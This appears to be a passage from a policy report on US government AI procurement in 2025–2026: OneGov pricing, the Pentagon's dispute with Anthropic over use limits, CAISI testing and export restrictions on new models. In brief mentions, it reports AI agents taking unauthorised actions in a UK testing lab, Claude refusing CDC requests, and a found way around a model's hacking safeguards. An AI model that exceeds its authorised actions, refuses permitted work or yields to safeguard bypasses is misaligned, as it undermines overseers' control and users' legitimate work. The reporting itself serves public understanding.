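The agency would pay more than it did before August 2025 if average use exceeded about $32 per person per month. In the last row, a tenth of the staff account for 92% of the bill. An analyst at the research firm Forrester warns of this kind of imbalance in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gartner, another research firm, says costs are hard to predict because vendors aren't open about how they count and bill tokens.

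The products also differ. Staff who typed questions into a chatbot in 2025 may now have AI agents that work on code for hours. These agents use far more tokens but may also do far more work, so a bigger bill in 2027 could still be good value.

Anthropic's smaller discount doesn't necessarily make Claude more expensive either. A 40% discount leaves the same bill 20% higher than a 50% discount does, but the two companies charge different prices before discounts, and their models need different numbers of tokens for a task.

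### Higher prices without a hold-up

Prices rose when the promotions ended, as Tillipman predicted. But the offers were always temporary, and Greg Barbaccia, then the federal government's chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that the price was unlikely to stay at $1. The developers honoured the offers to the end or extended them, so the new prices apply to renewals, and neither company broke or reopened a contract.

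There is little sign of a hold-up, because agencies had cheap alternatives. In October 2026, an agency that disliked the new ChatGPT price could have moved its staff to Gemini for 47 cents or Grok for 42 cents. Competition may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic still offered large discounts. Wilkinson reports that charging by use had already spread rapidly among private companies, so the switch wasn't aimed at the government.

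The case is weaker evidence that agencies kept their bargaining power. Nobody has published how many agencies switched. If most stayed and paid, the reason could be habit or a preference for the product. Some agencies may also not be looking for alternatives. Wilkinson points to a no-bid contract that the Department of Health and Human Services awarded to Anthropic, although this alone doesn't show that the department couldn't have bought from someone else.

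A percentage discount doesn't cap the price. If OpenAI doubled its normal rates, agencies would pay today's full price even with 50% off. The agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Under such clauses, the seller usually promises not to give comparable customers a better price, which wouldn't help agencies if OpenAI raised prices for everyone.

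Charging by use also moves the risk of higher usage costs from the developer to the agency. Under the flat price, OpenAI bore most of the cost when staff used ChatGPT more. Now the agency's bill rises as it comes to depend on the product. This may make the contract more stable because the developer, like the operators in Guasch's data that could pass on their costs, has less reason to renegotiate it.

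The next renewals, around the end of 2028, will probably be a harder test. Anthropic is launching a programme to help agencies use Claude, and OpenAI is offering training and onboarding, much as Microsoft sent in consultants. Agencies that connect AI agents to their records and software will also build up technical lock-in, which a year of chatbot use mostly didn't create.

### Data and safety terms

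The main data protection seems to have stayed in place after renewal. OpenAI promised in both 2025 and 2026 not to train its models on what customers enter into ChatGPT Enterprise. Carahsoft listed a similar protection for Claude in the one-dollar offer.

Some of GSA's terms with OpenAI look stronger than before. The 2026 agreement includes GSA's own AI terms and conditions for safeguarding government data, which the 2025 announcement didn't mention. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and cost savings, and there is a progress review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny. These records should help GSA in the next negotiation, because OpenAI would otherwise know far more than GSA about how heavily agencies relied on ChatGPT. But they cover only money and adoption, so the public can't learn from them whether the models are safe.

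GSA's announcements of the four 2025 offers and of OpenAI's renewal don't mention any duty to test models before release or to report safety incidents. The contracts may contain more than the announcements, but there is no public sign that any developer had a safety duty or dropped one at renewal. OneGov therefore provides much better evidence about how prices change than about how safety conditions change.

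Security checks may have weakened without any change to the deals. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agencies FedRAMP-authorised versions of their products. FedRAMP is the GSA programme that vets the security of cloud services. It says it now operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. It relies on outside assessors paid by the companies under review. GSA replied that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight and that the payments don't create an inherent conflict of interest. If the former employees are right, FedRAMP authorisation now gives agencies less assurance than it once did.

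## What happened to developers' limits on use in US government contracts?

The one-dollar deals showed how prices change when a contract ends, but they put no known safety term at risk. In a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to change two safety limits that the company had set on military use of Claude.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military users also used Claude through other companies' software, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs on classified networks. The most detailed account of the relationship is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit.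 The ruling relies mostly on facts neither side disputes.

Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under both limits for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and Anthropic heard only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

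In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove all its limits on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy in a memo that required the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). That wording could cover safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

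Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

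Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to keep a company's products out of its systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too risky for the government to use and too important for it to go without.

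Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform immediately. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance agency also stopped using Claude or began phasing it out.

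Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never reached a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendments

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It said the agreement protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, but it accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

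OpenAI has published only parts of its contract with the Pentagon. Those parts allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and refer to existing laws and policies on the sensitive uses, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

On 2 March, Altman posted amendments on X. Under a new clause, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Tillipman attributes the changes to public pressure. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make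 Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store.

The two companies' terms differ in several ways.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Two uses banned, even if lawful | All lawful uses allowed |
| Who interprets it first | Anthropic, by most accounts | The government |
| Unintended surveillance | No exception for it in the reported terms | Ban covers only intentional use |
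| If the law becomes looser | Ban stays the same | Unclear from the published text |
| Technical enforcement | None for the military usage policy | OpenAI runs filters on its own cloud |

**Interpretation.** Suppose the Pentagon wants to use a model to search commercially available location records for patterns in the movements of millions of Americans, and its lawyers conclude that this is legal. Anthropic's terms could still prohibit the search as mass surveillance, while OpenAI's terms would in practice allow it until someone successfully challenged the lawyers' conclusion.

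OpenAI's clauses have some value even if they only repeat the law. In Washington Technology, Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the Pentagon has promised OpenAI that it will respect those rights, OpenAI can at least claim a breach of contract.

Unless the full contract defines domestic surveillance, the added word **"intentionally"** may make the clause depend more on how officials describe a task than on what the model produces. For example, an analyst might ask a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive detailed profiles of 200 Americans who had written to that person. The Pentagon could say it had intended to investigate only the foreigner. Amodei had raised a very similar concern about Claude collecting more than its user intended, so the clause may not cover one of the main cases that worried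 Anthropic.

**Changes in the law.** OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the autonomous weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Tillipman doesn't consider this conclusive without the clause that explains how the contract incorporates the directive. The Pentagon writes that directive, so if the contract follows the latest version, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by revising the directive, without renegotiating the contract.

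OpenAI's agreement appears to give it stronger technical controls than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it provides the models only through its own cloud, runs classifiers that monitor how people use them, and has security-cleared employees involved. It also claims "full discretion" over these safeguards. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy. A monitor in the military version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

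The Pentagon therefore rejected written limits that Anthropic couldn't enforce and accepted a supplier that says it can block uses directly. The two arrangements may differ less than they appear to, because the published text doesn't settle whether the Pentagon can insist that OpenAI remove safeguards that block a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests it would want to. Altman told staff that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On this view, OpenAI can keep its safeguards only while its models are good enough for the Pentagon to tolerate them.

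### Why the type of contract decides the remedies

The Pentagon can buy AI under a standard federal contract or under an "other transaction", a more flexible agreement that agencies use for research, prototypes and some production. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an other transaction. OpenAI has not said which type it signed.

If the Pentagon used a model for surveillance that its contract forbids, a developer with a standard contract would usually have to keep supplying the model while it pursued a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It might win months or years later, and the remedy would usually be money. Money is a poor remedy for breach of a use limit because the surveillance would already have happened, the developer may have lost little money from it, and the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract.

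The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, so the developer has only the remedies it negotiated. These could range from a right to suspend the service immediately to almost nothing. A developer that bargains well could get more protection than a standard contract would give it, but a government that insists on "any lawful use" is unlikely to offer much.

The government may also get a developer's model through another company. When soldiers use Claude through Palantir's software, Anthropic's limits on use depend partly on its commercial agreement with Palantir and Palantir's agreement with the Pentagon. If the two agreements differ, Anthropic may have no direct claim against the government.

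OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. But termination can't undo a forbidden use, and it may not be a realistic option in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude, the government would have used its powers to keep the model running until the government had a replacement.

### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

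GSA soon proposed something similar for civilian agencies. The first draft of its standard AI clause included a licence for any lawful purpose. According to Tillipman, it would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's "discretionary policies".

The ban on refusals would probably have gone further than the licence, which stops a developer from objecting to a lawful use, because the ban could require the developer to change the model. For example, if an agency lawfully asked a model to profile benefit claimants and the model refused because of its general safety training, the developer could be in breach even though it had made no decision about that agency.

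The draft would also have replaced the vendor's own terms of use, which are the usual starting point. GSA pulled back from the broad licence in June, as Crowell & Moring reported, though the June text was still a proposal. Civilian agencies therefore came close to adopting the Pentagon's standard but had not done so by then.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that the government uses. Only the federal appeals court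 in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under the 2018 Act.

Judge Rita Lin heard the case on section 3252 in California. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all its claims except the claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin did not rule against every agency Anthropic had sued.

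Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. In the Pentagon's four-page justification, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have acted the same way over the contract terms alone. Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had worked with the same limits for two years without mentioning any supply chain risk.

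The government also changed its justification during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

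The government had also failed to follow required procedures. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, which the law requires the secretary to consider. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

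The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached nearly the opposite result on 25 September. The judges voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation.

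The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 Act was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so it required bad intent. The majority thought the word could simply mean to control something skilfully. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the Act applied to what Anthropic did, regardless of why. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

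The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that giving the company prompt notice and a later chance to respond was enough. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

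Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 Act, with its legislative history, as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. Henderson argued that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain source of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This objection is serious because the majority's reading would cover a vendor that openly stated its terms before the government signed.

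The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. An open contractual restriction fits more easily under "any person" and "manipulate" than under "an adversary" and "subvert". But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted and what process it owed Anthropic, and the different statutes can't fully explain that.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also gave different weight to similar incidents. Lin described how Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive talking to another vendor had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. The D.C.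 Circuit thought such incidents gave the Pentagon enough reason for doubt, even if nobody had intended any harm.

### What has happened since the rulings

The 2018 Act designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other dealings with Anthropic. This left Anthropic free to offer civilian agencies its discount in October.

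On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supports Henderson's reading and argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

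The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts rehear very few of their decisions, but the split between the two courts makes this case more likely to be reheard than most.

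### The best case for each side

The government's strongest argument is that elected officials should set these limits, because voters can remove the president and members of Congress for misusing military force or surveillance but can't remove Anthropic's executives. If a lawful form of surveillance is wrong, Congress can ban it for every agency and supplier. If each vendor set its own limits, the rules would depend on which model an agency happened to buy.

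Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack may not have time to call a supplier. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also can't fully inspect how a developer has trained its model, so it has to trust the developer to some extent.

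Anthropic's best argument is that it never agreed to the uses the Pentagon wanted. Contractors often restrict how the government may use their products, and the Pentagon had accepted these limits from the start. The developer may also know more than its customer about when a model fails, and the government's legal right to use a model in a certain way doesn't make that use safe. This second argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly moral.

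The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and can choose another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The two sides mainly disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

The Pentagon argued that changing its own supplier wouldn't be enough, because contractors might still use Claude in products they built for it. That concern is reasonable, but Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already address risks from subcontractors and that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memo. The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to reject Claude, and perhaps to keep it out of weapons systems that others build. It offers much less support for stopping a housing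 agency from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it for unrelated business.

### Who reopened the terms, and with what leverage?

In this dispute, the government tried to renegotiate existing terms, but Anthropic refused. The demand began as a condition for a new deployment, which would be an ordinary negotiation, but Hegseth's memo extended it to every AI contract. It is unclear whether the existing contracts were cancelled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

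OpenAI's agreement was new, so it doesn't count as a renegotiation either. Its March amendments do, if the parties had already signed the agreement. They are the only clear change to agreed use limits in the episode, and they tightened those limits. Employees and customers had demanded more protection than OpenAI first obtained, which shows that people outside a contract can sometimes influence its terms if they know about them. Here they knew because OpenAI had published some of the text and the dispute was front-page news, but most contract changes get far less attention.

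The episode resembles the government-led renegotiations that made up more than half of the cases in Guasch and colleagues' five-country sample. It fits the obsolescing bargain less well, because Anthropic had not sunk money into a mine or power plant that the government could use against it. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, so the threatened loss was at least 20 times a year's income from the agreement. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its power over Anthropic's other customers, which an ordinary buyer would not have had.

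The government had this leverage even before the courts had ruled. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company. Other developers may find that risk harder to accept, especially if they are smaller or earn more of their income from government work.

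Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. The Pentagon had signed similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, so Hegseth could point to other vendors in February. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard within hours of the ban. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Competition usually protects a government from suppliers that want to raise prices or test their models less carefully, but here it made it easier for the government to refuse a safeguard that a supplier wanted to keep.

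The Pentagon also seems to have been reluctant to lose Claude because it depended on the model. Tillipman cites Washington Post reports that Claude was generating proposed targets for the campaign in Iran and that commanders had become highly dependent on it. The six-month phase-out and the threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggest that the Pentagon depended on the model. Government agencies still sought Anthropic's newest technology after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

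None of this measures how dependent the Pentagon was. The strongest claims come from press reports, and any large organisation might need six months to replace important software. The Pentagon also announced a ban during a war, which suggests its leaders thought they could manage without Claude, or at least that threatening to remove it would work.

In the simple bargaining model, a customer that can't easily leave gives up a condition it values. The Pentagon may have wanted Anthropic's limits removed because it relied on Claude, but it instead used powers that an ordinary customer doesn't have. This is close to the Cairo Review's prediction that states will demand a right to override developers. However, officials might have made the same demand of a supplier they barely used, since the January memo applied to all suppliers and both Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics as well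 as its terms.

The case is good evidence that a government can heavily penalize a developer that keeps its limits, and that a developer may keep them anyway. It is much weaker evidence of how developers usually respond, because Anthropic had a large commercial business, a public reputation for safety and a surge of new users during the dispute, all of which made refusal easier. The Pentagon's dealings with other vendors may be more typical, but nobody outside those deals knows which limits the vendors asked for, or whether OpenAI's safeguards have ever stopped the military from doing what it wanted.

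## Do promises of testing and disclosure hold over time?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about limits that a developer had placed on the state, whereas testing and disclosure are duties placed on the developer. In the United States in 2026, officials gained more access to new models before release, but the public learned less about what officials found. This only partly fits the theory of hold-up, which suggests that a government that depends on a developer will enforce these duties less strictly.

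### Testing agreements under two presidents

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Nothing in the announcement obliged either company to hold back a model that tested badly. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports of their findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

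The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and told it to focus on national security risks and foreign competitors. When NIST announced the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said both partnerships continued under "updated MOUs".

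A new administration reopened agreements that its predecessor had signed, much as new governments in Latin America reopened road and water concessions. The government has published neither the original nor the revised agreements, so outsiders can't check whether any duties were removed. The 2026 announcement puts more weight on national security and international competition, and it allows testing in classified settings. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order when he returned to office, but CAISI doesn't seem to have lost access, and more companies have signed up.

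CAISI's freedom to publish was less durable. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to work with other agencies. The order, signed on 2 June, asked the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

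Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. The letter cites two CAISI evaluations, both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Budd may have chosen examples that the administration would like, but CAISI may also have been publishing less about American models before the pause.

There is little sign that developers asked the government to stay silent. The reported reasons were fear that people would misuse powerful models and disagreement within the administration about who should test them. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only a week earlier. Developers may still benefit if nobody outside government can read an unfavourable result, but such a benefit isn't evidence of capture.

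CAISI has also become less separate from the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to two presidential advisers whom the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited to help run the office about six months earlier. The move could give testers more influence over decisions but also make it harder for them to publish anything that embarrasses the president.

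The voluntary framework that followed in August also combines wider access with little publicity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes terms that give the government 30 days to review a model before release. During that time, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and covers closed models only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either criterion.

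An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration cut this to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Companies therefore seem to have weakened the condition before it took effect.

### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, to find and fix software weaknesses. The US Commerce Department restricted both within three days.

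| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model. Anthropic turns both off for everyone. |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide. |

The restriction relied on export control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer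 Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that weaker models, including its competitors', could do the same things without it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The administration held that Anthropic hadn't taken the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

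Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the model still went offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before that, but the results had little influence on the decision. The article attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A developer might reasonably conclude that passing the government's tests gives it little protection.

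### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity.

The company's own list, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is longer and more specific:

- Early access for government testers to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help.
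- Prompt notice of serious ways around the safeguards, and reports on misuse before Anthropic publishes them.
- Computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Only the company's list includes early access by name, although the letter's "protocols and standards" may cover it. Anthropic describes its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it didn't concede all of them in June. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

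Commerce's power to bring the restrictions back is clearer. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. The final letter allows Commerce to consider new controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It sets no criteria for this and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to Spencer Fane.

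Before June, Anthropic could in principle have left its testing agreement, which was voluntary. Now the government can threaten to take Anthropic's newest models off the market if the company stops cooperating. This makes the duty harder to escape, but what it requires is less clear. A water company that must connect 10,000 homes can tell when it has met its obligation, but Anthropic has to satisfy officials who can change their minds and who might use the same threat to win something unrelated to safety. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that in August five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models, and how a company could challenge a decision.

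It is unclear whether this counts as opportunistic renegotiation. The Amazon report gave the government new information, which it could have taken seriously in good faith. But if other available models could do the same things, the report is a poor reason for restricting only Anthropic's.

The government also pressured OpenAI, so the episode wasn't only about the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI initially offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". In July, CNBC reported that both companies would need government approval for their lists of early users. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes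 that a White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. The June executive order also rules out mandatory licensing, but after what happened to Anthropic, few developers would feel free to refuse a government request.

US agencies did depend on Claude by then. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into products used across the federal government. That dependence didn't stop the Commerce Department, but the case is a fairly easy test because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. Few agencies can have relied on the two that became unavailable. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that had been running its benefits system for two years.

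### Britain's access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, several leading companies supported a role for governments in such testing, but this created no legal duty. Britain changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its remit. Developers continued to share models with it. The institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch.

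Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained the decision.

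The export controls are one plausible explanation. A company that recently lost two models because foreigners could use them has good reason to be careful about sending an unreleased one to a foreign government. British officials reportedly feared that American developers were falling into line with the Trump administration. If so, pressure from one government weakened a developer's promise to another government.

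Retaliation is a less convincing explanation. In August, the institute's testers had caught both Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab. Yet OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the same time as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. One missed model may be an exception, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent", partly because the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI.

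The institute has continued to publish alarming findings. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The models had no safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Publishing this result is evidence against the fear that testers will keep quiet to preserve their access. But it isn't a very demanding test of their independence, because the institute said the result supported OpenAI's own rating of the models' hacking abilities as "Critical". Publishing a finding that a developer had underestimated the danger would be better evidence.

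### Developers' own safety frameworks

Governments also rely on promises that developers make to the public. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond if they find them. A company can revise its framework without anyone else's agreement, so these promises are easier to change than a contract.

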